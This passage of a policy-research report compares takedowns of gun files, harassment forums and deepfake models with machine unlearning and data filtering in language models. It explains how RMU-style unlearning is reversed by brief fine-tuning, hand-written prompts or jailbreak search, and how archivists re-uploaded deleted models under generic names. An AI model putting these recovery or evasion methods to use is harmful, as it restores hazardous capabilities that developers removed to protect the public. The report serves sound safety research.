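In this example, publishing the design cuts the total cost by 87%, and taking it down afterwards raises the total by less than 1%. Cheaper printers then lower the total by much more than the takedown raised it. The takedown could still deter a curious hobbyist who already owns a printer and knows how to use it, since that person needs only the design.

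The trade association's head estimated that the number of 3D printers worldwide had grown from 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million, and some now sell for a few hundred dollars. Most people had no use for a gun file in 2013, but many more could use one today.

### What police figures can show

The best official figures, from a US Justice Department report that Lieb cites, count the privately made guns that police recovered in connection with crimes and reported to federal authorities. The number rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to nearly 27,500 in 2023. These guns are often called "ghost guns" because they have no serial number and are hard to trace. The Justice Department concluded that criminals were increasingly using printed guns, but its report did not give the number of printed guns in these totals. People also make ghost guns from kits and unfinished metal parts, so 27,500 is only an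 upper limit on the printed guns counted in 2023.

Part of the rise may be due to police getting better at recognising and reporting these weapons. Printers also became cheaper and more common over the same period, and designers could release new files.

None of this shows what the takedown achieved. The figures start four years after the order, so there is no earlier period to compare them with. Even an exact count of printed guns would not show how many came from the Liberator files, or how many more people would have printed one if Defense Distributed had kept the files on its site. The number could have risen whether or not the takedown prevented some crimes. Individual cases can't show the takedown's effect either. Police say the person who killed UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in 2024 probably used a printed gun, which shows that such weapons can be deadly but not whether the takedown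 made them rarer.

### Removing knowledge before and after a model's release

The appeals court's reasoning about unpublished files applies well to open-weight models. A developer can release the weights later, but cannot recall them once people have downloaded them. Users have also re-uploaded models that a hosting site removed. Developers should therefore test for hazardous knowledge and remove it before release. If a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can still change it for everyone at once after release.

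The State Department's review took nearly two years, during which Defense Distributed could not lawfully post files that officials might have cleared. A similar delay in releasing a model would hold up a great deal of harmless use along with any dangerous use, so a review before release needs a deadline and a clear standard.

Better designs can also make an old file irrelevant. The Liberator fires one shot, and Defense Distributed was soon seeking permission to post files for parts of more capable weapons. Old copies of a model may likewise matter less as newer models overtake them, so a permanent copy won't necessarily stay dangerous. But a newer model that still has the hazardous knowledge can also make one developer's careful removal irrelevant.

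The comparison is limited because a model can answer questions, while a gun file contains only a fixed design. Someone whose first attempt fails can describe the problem to a model and ask what went wrong. The model may then supply some of the skill that the file leaves out, though not the equipment, materials or hands-on practice. Few working guns seem to have followed the first 100,000 downloads, but because a model may help more than a file, this is not much reassurance about models.

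## What followed the removal of Kiwi Farms, MrDeepfakes and Civitai models

The Liberator files survived their takedown because a gun design is a small file that anyone can keep. A website should be easier to remove, since it also needs a server, an address and visitors who know where to find it. In 2022 technology companies cut off service to the harassment forum Kiwi Farms. In May 2025 the deepfake site MrDeepfakes closed, and the sharing site Civitai banned AI models that imitate real people. Researchers and journalists tracked what happened after each of these events.

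### Kiwi Farms moves from address to address

Members of the forum Kiwi Farms harass people, many of them transgender or disabled, often after publishing their personal details. In August 2022 a member falsely told police that a Canadian transgender activist had committed murders, and armed officers came to her home. She started a Twitter campaign urging companies to stop serving the forum. On 3 September Cloudflare, which had protected the forum from attacks that flood a site with traffic, dropped it as a customer. Days earlier, Cloudflare had predicted that doing so would only slow the forum down for a while.

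In *No Easy Way Out*, researchers from Cambridge and Edinburgh combined a full copy of Kiwi Farms' public posts with a commercial service's estimates of its web traffic. The day after Cloudflare stopped protecting the forum, about 60% of visits went to its Russian address. A second protection company withdrew on 5 September, and visitors moved through four more addresses in under two weeks. By 18 September every address had failed. The forum returned on 27 September, and by 22 October nearly all its traffic was back at the original address, though at about half the earlier volume. A large network operator then blocked the forum, which kept it offline for another week.

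The owner could keep rebuilding the forum because he controlled all its content and could restore it on a new server. He eventually hosted it through his own company. The forum's operators also posted 107 announcements on Telegram, mostly about where members could find the site and what had gone wrong. The campaigners lost interest much sooner and had almost stopped tweeting by the time the forum came back.

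While the forum was down, many members talked on Telegram instead. At times the forum and its Telegram channels together carried more messages than the forum alone had before. Chat messages are usually shorter than forum posts, so the higher count doesn't show that members had become more active. Most gradually returned once the forum was working again, and activity on its main rival did not change significantly.

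By the end of 2022, the forum's posts and active users had also fallen by about half. The researchers report that 87% of casual users and about half of the core members left. The fall in daily activity is better evidence of the shutdown's effect than those percentages. The percentages probably overstate it because they are shares of everyone who had posted since 2013, including people who had lost interest years earlier.

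That fall may not have lasted. The forum regained its earlier level of activity at some point before moving mainly to the dark web, which requires special software, in mid-2023. Nearly 1,500 people had joined in the months after Cloudflare's decision, and for the first two weeks their posts scored at least twice as high for toxicity as before. The researchers had no data on harassment outside the forum, so these figures can't show whether its victims were any safer.

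### A 48-hour duty to remove images

Cloudflare dropped Kiwi Farms under public pressure and without a court order. For intimate images, the US Congress gave victims a legal right to demand removal through the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. The Act also makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It does not criminalise creating or possessing such images, according to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026).

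The Act also gave platforms a year to set up a removal procedure, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to delete an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). According to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the duty covers a broad range of websites and apps where users post material, and each violation can cost a platform $53,088.

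This duty goes further than copyright notice and takedown, which sets no fixed deadline and doesn't require hosts to look for other copies. But a victim still has to contact each platform separately, and an edited version of an image may not count as identical. The duty also doesn't cover the AI models that produce the images.

### What happened after MrDeepfakes closed

MrDeepfakes was one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people). It grew out of an earlier removal, launching a week after Reddit banned a deepfake forum in 2018. MrDeepfakes closed in early May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. According to a notice on the site, a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn. The timing suggests that the Act played a part, but nobody has confirmed this.

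Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. They named 4chan, which is already well known, but withheld the names of the other two to avoid sending them visitors. On 4chan they studied a board for adult requests, where 86% of a sample of 1,000 opening posts asked for fake sexual images of someone. Most targets seemed to be private individuals, such as the poster's classmates, coworkers or girlfriend.

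Each forum also has sections for other kinds of pornography, which the Act should have affected much less. The researchers combined these into a synthetic control, a weighted average that had closely followed the deepfake section before the bill passed:

Expected posts in week *t* = w₁G₁ₜ + w₂G₂ₜ + … + wₙGₙₜ

Each *G* is the number of posts in one of the other sections that week. The weights *w* cannot be negative, and they add up to 1. In an invented example, two sections have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and later receive 1,000 and 500 posts in a week, so the deepfake section is expected to receive 850. If it receives 1,100, the gap is 250.

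To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as if it were the affected one. They then ranked the sections by how far each departed from its expected path, adjusting for how well that path had fitted beforehand.

| Forum and section | Average weekly gap after the bill passed | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more posts | 1st of 10 |
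| Forum A, deepfakes | 737 more posts | 1st of 27 |
| Forum A, deepfakes | 111 more newly active contributors | 1st of 27 |
| Forum B, "AI-generated" | 103 more posts | 1st of 51 |
| Forum B, "AI-generated" | 11 more newly active contributors | 1st of 56 |
| Forum B, "Fakes" | 17 more posts | 23rd of 43 |
| Forum B, "Celebrities" | 65 fewer posts | 8th of 48 |

No forum shows a clear fall in deepfake activity. The one decrease, in Forum B's celebrity section, is small enough to be due to chance.

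It is much less certain that the Act or the closure caused the increases. Posting on Forum A began to diverge from its expected path in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. That was around the time of a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, and users may also have been anticipating the American law. 4chan was offline for 11 days in April, which makes its trend harder to interpret. Ranking first out of ten also has a one in ten probability of happening by chance. AI tools were improving throughout the period, which would increase the number of deepfakes without affecting other genres. That growth would appear in the synthetic control estimate as an effect of the Act or the closure.

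Forum B is the hardest to interpret because its "AI-generated" tag covers anything made with AI tools, which can include images of people who don't exist. Use of the "Fakes" tag, which is specifically for images altered to look like someone else, stayed close to the expected level.

The increases also seem too large to come only from former MrDeepfakes users. MrDeepfakes averaged about 130 posts a week (about 48,700 over roughly seven years), whereas Forum A alone gained 737 a week. MrDeepfakes may have been busier towards the end, but probably not by that much.

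Still, displacement has happened in similar cases. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a study of two laws against sex trafficking that the US Congress passed in 2018. Two large sites for sex advertisements closed within weeks, but within months the number of advertisements and the number of visitors to offshore sites had risen significantly.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that the three forums were taking images down, but their data ended nearly eight months before the legal duty to do so began. Their study is therefore evidence about the new crime and the closure of MrDeepfakes, but it cannot show whether the 48-hour rule works.

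### Enforcement since May 2026

When the rule took effect, the FTC (2026) opened a website where people can report platforms that break it. The FTC also sent warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The companies appeared to offer victims no way to request removal, but the letters were not a formal finding that they had broken the law. In September, the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which advises people still waiting after 48 hours for a platform to remove their images.

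Prosecutors have also seized whole sites. In June the US Justice Department seized several that had published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). In September New York prosecutors seized 12 more, which carried sexual images of 1,200 people, as Cole (2026) reported in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*.

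These actions show that the authorities are enforcing the law, but not how many images have disappeared or how many people have stopped seeing them. They also give a one-sided picture, because prosecutors and journalists have nothing to announce when a platform deletes every reported image on time. A fair test would follow a sample of reported images and check how many reappeared on the same platform or elsewhere.

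### The models that Civitai deleted

Many deepfakes are made with models that people share online. Someone can fine-tune a general image generator on photographs of one person and publish the result as a small add-on file. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of 2,000 such models studied more closely, 96% depicted women.

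In May 2025 Civitai banned models that recreate real people. It cited new laws in the United States and Europe, and its payment processors had also pressured it. 404 Media expected the ban to significantly hamper the production of nonconsensual pornography, "at least temporarily" (*Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*).

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. But it had announced the ban in advance, and users were already organising to save copies. They re-uploaded more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face, one of the most popular sites for sharing AI models. The copies had generic names such as "Test model", so searching the site for a celebrity didn't find them. To find them, people had to use a separate website that the archivists had built.

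About one in ten of the deleted models seem to have reappeared on Hugging Face, based on these figures. Both numbers are minimums, and there may have been more copies elsewhere. Users probably saved the most popular models first, in which case the copies would account for much more than a tenth of the earlier downloads.

The advance notice clearly helped the archivists. China's block of Instagram suggests that a sudden restriction drives more people to look for a way around it. But the argument for acting suddenly is strong when files can be downloaded, because a warning gives people time to copy them.

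*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the models stayed on Hugging Face for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. The paper argues that they broke Hugging Face's rule against sexual content made without consent, but 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly banned models of real people. A model can produce innocent pictures of someone as well as sexual ones, so a host has to judge what people are likely to use it for.

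In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied the same 4chan board for 41 days in early 2026. They found 4,216 working links to models, including 1,451 to models that their publishers described as sexual. One archive site hosted 98.7% of these sexual models. Of the models on that site, 63.0% had disappeared from their original host at least once, but anyone could still download them.

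This is good evidence that deleting a model at its source often fails to remove it. But the researchers counted only links that still worked, which excluded any model that had vanished everywhere, so 63% is not the share of deleted models that survive.

The archive may also be a weak point, because closing it would break nearly all these links at once, much as closing Megaupload broke links to pirated films. Users who had kept the files could upload them again, but they would have to rebuild the collection and tell everyone where it was. Altered text models are just as persistent. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) describes how repackaged copies stay available from other accounts after a host removes the original.

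### Downloaded weights and hosted models

Downloaded weights are as hard to recall as the Liberator files, and a site such as Hugging Face can delete only its own copy. A re-uploaded copy is also complete, so whoever downloads it avoids the work of restoring knowledge to a model from which a developer had removed it.

People can use a hosted model only through a company's service. If the company withdraws it, they can't go back to an old version unless the weights have leaked.

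In 2022, OpenAI released DALL-E 2 but kept its weights private and filtered both requests and results. Researchers still got some sexual images out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make sexual deepfakes of particular people on a large scale. A few months later, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion with a filter that users could switch off, and modified versions became effective tools for making such images. Hosting was not the only difference, because OpenAI had also filtered sexual material out of its training data.

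A hosted model is easy to withdraw only when the company agrees to do it or a court can force it to. Kiwi Farms also ran on servers, but it was hard to remove because its owner had all the content and wanted it back online.

xAI left the controls on its hosted model, Grok, too loose. From late December 2025, people used Grok's image-editing feature to make sexual images of others without their consent, at a peak rate of 7,751 an hour. xAI had the power to stop this centrally, but even switching Grok off would not have removed the existing images, which people can copy like any other file.

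### How much lost convenience is worth

Kamachee and colleagues argue that removal still helps once copies exist, rejecting what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that it is pointless by then. They say friction stops casual users, and that many of the people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill. They cite studies in which demoting or delisting pirate sites led people to buy more films legally. The comparison with piracy is weaker than it looks, because film viewers had a lawful way to get what they wanted.

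The requests on 4chan are more direct evidence. Cui and colleagues counted 16,876 requests for fake sexual images in 41 days and could match only 22.6% of them to a response. The true share is probably higher, because their software would have missed some faces. Still, thousands of people were asking strangers to make these images although the models were free to download. Just 61 users posted about a fifth of all the fake images and videos on the board. The skill and effort required evidently still hold many people back, although websites that do the work for them are lowering that barrier.

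Civitai's ban probably made finding models of celebrities somewhat less convenient too. Before it, anyone could search one popular site for a celebrity's name. Afterwards people had to know about the archive, which a casual user may never have heard of. However, there are no before-and-after download figures to show how many people gave up. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched for terms that often go with abusive sexual models and got more than 29,000 results, most of them on Civitai. This suggests that plenty of related material remains, though a suggestive name doesn't prove what a model is for.

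The ban may also have come too late to help most victims. Most targets used to be celebrities, partly because making a model of someone took many photographs. In the 4chan study, 55.8% of the fake images and videos showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research on other sites. Newer tools can work from a single photograph without a model of the person, so deleting thousands of models of famous women does little to protect other people, such as a student whose classmate has her school picture.

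The value of a partial reduction depends on how many people it takes to cause the harm. If half the members of a harassment forum leave, its targets may receive less abuse, although the most committed members probably do the most damage. Each teenager who gives up on making a deepfake may spare a particular victim. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon is a much harder case, because even a 90% cut in downloads might not stop the one person who would use it for that purpose.

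## Unlearning hazardous knowledge in trained models

Civitai deleted models of real people, but they came back intact because users had saved exact copies. If a developer uses unlearning on a model before releasing it, every later copy should also lack the hazardous knowledge, provided that unlearning removed it from the weights. Most of the methods researchers have tested leave much of the knowledge in the weights, and a small amount of further training brings it back.

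### The WMDP questions

Much of this research uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on a different unlearning method, reports that 1,273 of the questions are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

A public test of dangerous knowledge could spread that knowledge. Specialists therefore wrote WMDP's questions about material that leads up to the most dangerous information, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. Other experts removed questions they considered too sensitive. Lawyers helped check the set against US export controls, including the arms regulations that the State Department had used against the Liberator files.

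Li and colleagues kept 122 of the removed biology questions private. One model scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable stand-in for more dangerous ones. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Li and colleagues thought a low score was more informative, since a model that fails the questions probably lacks the knowledge, but later research has cast doubt on this.

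### How RMU works

The same paper introduced an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. At each layer of the network, every token produces a list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer uses. RMU trains the model so that hazardous text produces useless activations and other text produces the usual ones. It does this by making the following quantity as small as possible:

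L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖² over tokens *t* in hazardous text

L_retain = average of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖² over tokens *t* in harmless text

h_old(t) and h_new(t) are the original and altered models' activations at one chosen layer. The vector *u* is a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, *c* sets how far to push the activations in that direction, and α sets the weight given to preserving everything else.

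Suppose each token's activations were just two numbers and the target c·u were (6, 8). A hazardous token with activations (1, 2) adds 5² + 6² = 61 to the forget term. Training pushes its activations towards (6, 8), where the token would add nothing. If all hazardous tokens end up there, the later layers receive the same meaningless signal whatever the text was about. If the same update also moves a harmless token from (3, 1) to (4, 1), the retain term rises by 1, which discourages the update.

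Li and colleagues used biology papers and computer security documents as the forget set, and Wikipedia articles as the harmless text. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. A model that guesses scores 25%. MMLU is a general test covering 57 subjects.

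| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

### Why a score near chance proves little

A model can score 25% because it lacks the knowledge or because something stops it from using that knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), for example, describes a method that redirects a model's activations while the model is running and never changes the weights. Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, while its MMLU score fell by less than one point. This result is very similar to RMU's, even though all the knowledge was still in the weights.

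RMU changes the weights, but only in three layers. Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, and Ren and colleagues classify it as suppression. To look for hidden knowledge, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the model's activations, but these did only slightly better than chance. They also tried an automated search for prompts that defeat safeguards. It got answers from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500.

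That search covered only one question from each subject. Deeb and Roger (2024) report in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that Li and some of the same colleagues later got past RMU with hand-written prompts. The classifiers could also detect only what appeared in the activations, so their failure is weak evidence about what remained in the weights.

A very low score can even be a warning sign. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model retrained without the forget set might still give partly correct answers by drawing on the rest of its training. A model that scores no better than chance may therefore be suppressing answers that the retrained model would get right.

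### Telling hidden facts from deleted ones

If an unlearned model's score recovers quickly when it is retrained on the missing material, the model may have kept the knowledge, or the retraining may have taught it the answers again. Deeb and Roger separated these possibilities by using facts that do not help anyone guess each other, such as the years of unrelated historical events. After they made the model unlearn all the facts, a tester retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest.

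If unlearning had only hidden the facts, training the model on some of them could undo the hiding for all of them. This training should not help with the held-back facts if unlearning had deleted them, because learning when one event happened doesn't reveal the date of another.

Their formal standard for deletion is I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where U(θ) is the model's weights after unlearning, Y is the correct answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If the answer has been deleted, the weights would not be predictably different had the answer been 1949 instead of 1948.

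Deeb and Roger tested RMU, a version of gradient ascent, and training on wrong answers, mainly using the model Llama 3 8B. One set of facts came from WMDP, after they had removed questions that overlapped. They calculated:

Recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on held-back facts after retraining) ÷ (original model's accuracy after the same retraining)

For facts the model learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge. An 88% rate overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scored 60% (an invented figure) and guessing alone would score 25%, an 88% recovery rate would mean a score of about 53%. The model would have regained 28 of its original 35 points above chance, or 80%.

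Two checks support the method. In the first, Deeb and Roger trained a model on invented people's birthdays that it had never seen. It got at most 31% of the held-back birthdays right, so the training taught it very little about them. In the second, they hid birthdays that a model had learned. Its accuracy on them fell to 35%, and retraining restored it to 83%.

The test is better at showing that unlearning failed than that it worked. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts might not reveal the others. The test also works only when the facts can't be inferred from one another, so it cannot test skills such as programming.

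Testing unlearning on invented facts can make it look more effective than it is. When Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays shortly before unlearning them, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) also found that models of text and images lose recently taught facts faster than those from their original training. A developer can remove recent additions by reverting to an earlier version of the model. For knowledge from the original training, the paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a model cannot forget it without losing some of its other knowledge.

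### Recovery cost

Recovery cost is the computing, money and data that someone needs to restore knowledge that a developer has removed from a model through unlearning. A high recovery cost can deter people from restoring the knowledge, just as friction can deter them from reaching a blocked website.

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured part of the effort needed to restore dangerous knowledge by counting training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. They examined versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that different methods had made to forget biology or resist harmful training. Nine of these started with WMDP biology scores between 20% and 34%. Under the fastest settings, all nine scored above 60% after an average of 20 to 66 steps, depending on the version. The slowest version used a method designed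 specifically to resist such training.

Under the least effective settings, the slowest model's score rose from 29% to 31% in 510 steps, and several others recovered only partly. A developer who tested only those settings would greatly overestimate the protection.

Unlearning can also be reversed with little data. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that training on 60 examples brought an unlearned Zephyr-7B back to 63% on the biology questions, almost exactly the score Li and colleagues measured before unlearning. Unlike Deeb and Roger, the researchers did not hold facts back from training, but 60 examples probably could not have taught the model the answers to so many questions. With a new safeguard, the score reached only 36%.

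None of these studies gives the recovery cost in dollars, but a few dozen training steps on a model of this size require little computing. Suppose a new method raises that cost from $50 to $5,000 (invented figures). The extra protection lasts only until someone posts a restored copy, and it is worth little if the same knowledge is available elsewhere for $100.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that fine-tuning on harmless data can bring back forgotten content. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines why. In its experiments, training on unrelated material moved the weights back towards their values before unlearning, apparently because the forgotten and remaining concepts shared features. Someone who adapts an open-weight model for a legitimate purpose might therefore weaken its protection without knowing it.

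Users of a hosted model can't retrain it unless the company lets them. Li and colleagues designed RMU mainly for this case and explicitly excluded later fine-tuning from their threat model. A company can apply unlearning to a model just before deploying it, and users can then try to get around it only with prompts.

### Attempts to make recovery harder

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model can retain knowledge that its outputs don't reveal. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were nearly identical. When they taught both models Korean, the originally bilingual one learned it much faster. A randomly initialized model trained to imitate the English-only one learned Korean almost as slowly as the English-only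 model did.

This suggests a way to remove knowledge. A developer first unlearns it in the usual way, then trains a new model to imitate the unlearned one, a process called distillation. The new model copies the behaviour but not the hidden knowledge. To save computing, Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

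N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old model to replace. The weights are unchanged when α is 0 and fully replaced by noise when α and β are both 1. More damage makes the knowledge harder to recover but takes more computation to repair.

At its strongest setting, this method made the removed knowledge as hard to recover as it is in a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing that retraining takes. That result comes from small models made to forget either Korean or multiplication and division. The method also made knowledge harder to recover on the WMDP benchmark. It needs much more computing than RMU, but many developers already distil large models into cheaper ones and could unlearn the hazardous knowledge first.

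Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the reason that ordinary unlearning is so easy to reverse. A model's activations vary a great deal in a few directions, which many texts share, and only slightly in many others. Most unlearning methods mainly change the few dominant directions. In a simplified analysis, the share of a change that retraining reverses is:

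Share reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−k·σ²·T)

Here σ² is the amount of variation in a direction, T is the number of training steps and k is a constant. As an invented example, suppose k·σ² is 0.1 for a dominant direction and 0.001 for a minor one. After 50 steps, retraining has reversed 99% of the change in the dominant direction but only 5% in the minor one.

Xiao and colleagues therefore designed Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which concentrates on the minor directions. They tested it with the split between known and held-back facts that Deeb and Roger had introduced. They also tried it with CIR, an earlier technique that filters dominant directions out of each training update, and with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP cybersecurity:

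| Method | After unlearning | Held-back facts after retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | Not applicable | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The best combination greatly improved on RMU and hardly affected general knowledge. Most of the gain came from CIR, and MCU on its own made little difference. The result also depends on how hard the tester tries. Rosati and colleagues found that the same model could look well protected under one group of settings and almost unprotected under another.

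Rosati and colleagues also proved a limit on a broad class of defences that slow further training. They showed how to alter a model's weights so that its answers stay the same but retraining becomes much slower. But someone who knows enough about the defence can restore the original speed, with a proportionate increase in the model's size. Such defences could still stop casual or accidental recovery of the knowledge, much as blocking a website stops people who won't bother with a VPN. The proof covers only defences that slow training, so it does not rule out methods that remove the knowledge.

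Evaluation has improved less evenly than unlearning methods. Many researchers now report how well unlearning survives retraining. But *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a paper from November, still measured forgetting in its WMDP experiments by how far accuracy on the benchmark's questions fell.

### Choosing what to forget

Most experiments start with a ready-made forget set, the examples a model should unlearn. A real developer might be told only to make a model forget a subject, and would have to find the right examples among trillions of words. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem using songs and books. The aim was to stop models from reproducing 50 chosen works word for word without affecting other works.

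Parts of the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" appeared in at least 147 documents in one training collection. The researchers also found lines from the song on the web in a computer program and a sandwich review. A developer who removed only the official lyrics would miss most of these copies.

Jha and colleagues built some forget sets by searching large text collections for each work. They built another from the exact passages used later in the test, which a real developer could not do. They then counted how many passages each model could still reproduce. The table shows the average fall in that count for three models, using one of the search-built sets and the exact set.

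| Unlearning method | Search-built set: chosen works | Search-built set: other works | Exact set: chosen works | Exact set: other works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | 100% | 84.9% |
| UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | 100% | 84.1% |
| RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | 67.5% | 66.1% |

Every combination of forget set and method that suppressed most of the chosen works also suppressed most of the others. The same search-built set gave very different results with different methods, so a developer can't judge a forget set separately from the method used with it.

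Hazardous knowledge may be even harder to remove, because it has no official text to search for. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, asks whether forgetting Joe Biden would include forgetting the colour of his cat. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. A developer who removes knowledge of a dangerous pathogen similarly has to decide whether to remove the ordinary biology related to it.

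*Confess What You Know* (2026) proposes questioning the model and building the forget set from its answers. This could catch facts that a text search misses. For hazardous knowledge, though, it would collect the dangerous answers in one place, and the developer would have to keep that list secret.

### Damage to nearby knowledge

Li and colleagues hoped that training on a sample of papers would remove a whole area of hazardous knowledge, and the results on their private questions suggest that the effect spread. But it also spread to harmless knowledge. Scores for introductory virology and computer security fell sharply, though RMU largely preserved college-level biology and computer science. An average over 57 subjects can hide this damage, because a total loss in one subject has little effect on the overall score.

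The damage varies greatly between experiments. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by one point in the original study, but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 65.1% to 45.5% when Xiao and colleagues used it to remove biology knowledge. Making the removed knowledge harder to recover can add to the damage. *SAUL* (2026) compared several methods after adjusting them all to score close to chance on WMDP. One designed to resist recovery scored 41.4% on MMLU, compared with 53.5% for another method.

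Some loss of related knowledge may be unavoidable because the subjects overlap. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method meant to confine knowledge of biology to particular weights during training so that a developer can remove it later. The resulting model did worse on medicine, chemistry and environmental science too. An ordinary model could have reached the same level in those subjects with 38% less computing.

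The people who lose most from unlearning are often those who protect others, such as virologists and security staff. Li and colleagues suggested giving the public the unlearned model and letting approved users access the original through the developer's servers. That would reduce the harm to defenders, but a developer that releases the original weights can't restrict them to approved users.

### Rebuilding a missing answer

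Unlearning with a method like RMU resembles delisting because the information stays in place and only the usual way of reaching it stops working. A developer trying to remove a song with scattered copies has the same trouble as a copyright owner dealing with mirrors.

Delisting is much more precise than unlearning. Google can remove one link from searches for one name and leave all other results alone. Nobody has shown that unlearning can be nearly as selective.

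Another difference is that a search engine can only return pages that exist. If every copy of an article disappears, Google can't reconstruct it from other articles, but a model sometimes can. Jha and colleagues cite research in which models completed passages word for word even after exact matches had been removed from their training data. A model can also keep a skill after forgetting the material it learned the skill from. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that learned to reason from a set of mathematical solutions and must later forget them. It might no longer answer those problems but still solve many similar ones.

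Suppose a dangerous task requires three facts that a developer has deleted from a model, and the model can work out each one from ordinary science 70% of the time (these figures are invented). If working out one fact is independent of working out the others, the model gets all three right in 0.7³, or 34%, of attempts. A more capable model that works out each fact 90% of the time gets all three right in 73% of attempts. The same deletion therefore protects less as models get better at reasoning.

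The main tests of unlearning do not measure whether a model can work out removed knowledge by reasoning. In Li and colleagues' evaluation, the model had to answer multiple-choice questions immediately, without reasoning first. Deeb and Roger chose facts that nobody could deduce, because they wanted to know what was stored in the weights. An unlearning method could do well on both tests and still leave a model able to rebuild much of the removed knowledge.

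Deletion probably helps most with details that people discovered through long trial and error, since a model cannot easily derive those from a textbook. It helps least with conclusions that follow from widely taught science.

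## Filtering hazardous material out of training data

Models that have unlearned hazardous knowledge often regain it after a little retraining. Data filtering keeps the material out of training, much like stopping a document before anyone publishes it. As with the gun files that nobody had released yet, there are then no dangerous copies to recall.

That advantage applies to only one model, because other developers can still train on the documents. Filtering also comes before the most expensive stage of development, so a developer who later finds that the filter missed something can't run it again on the finished weights.

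### A filter for biology papers

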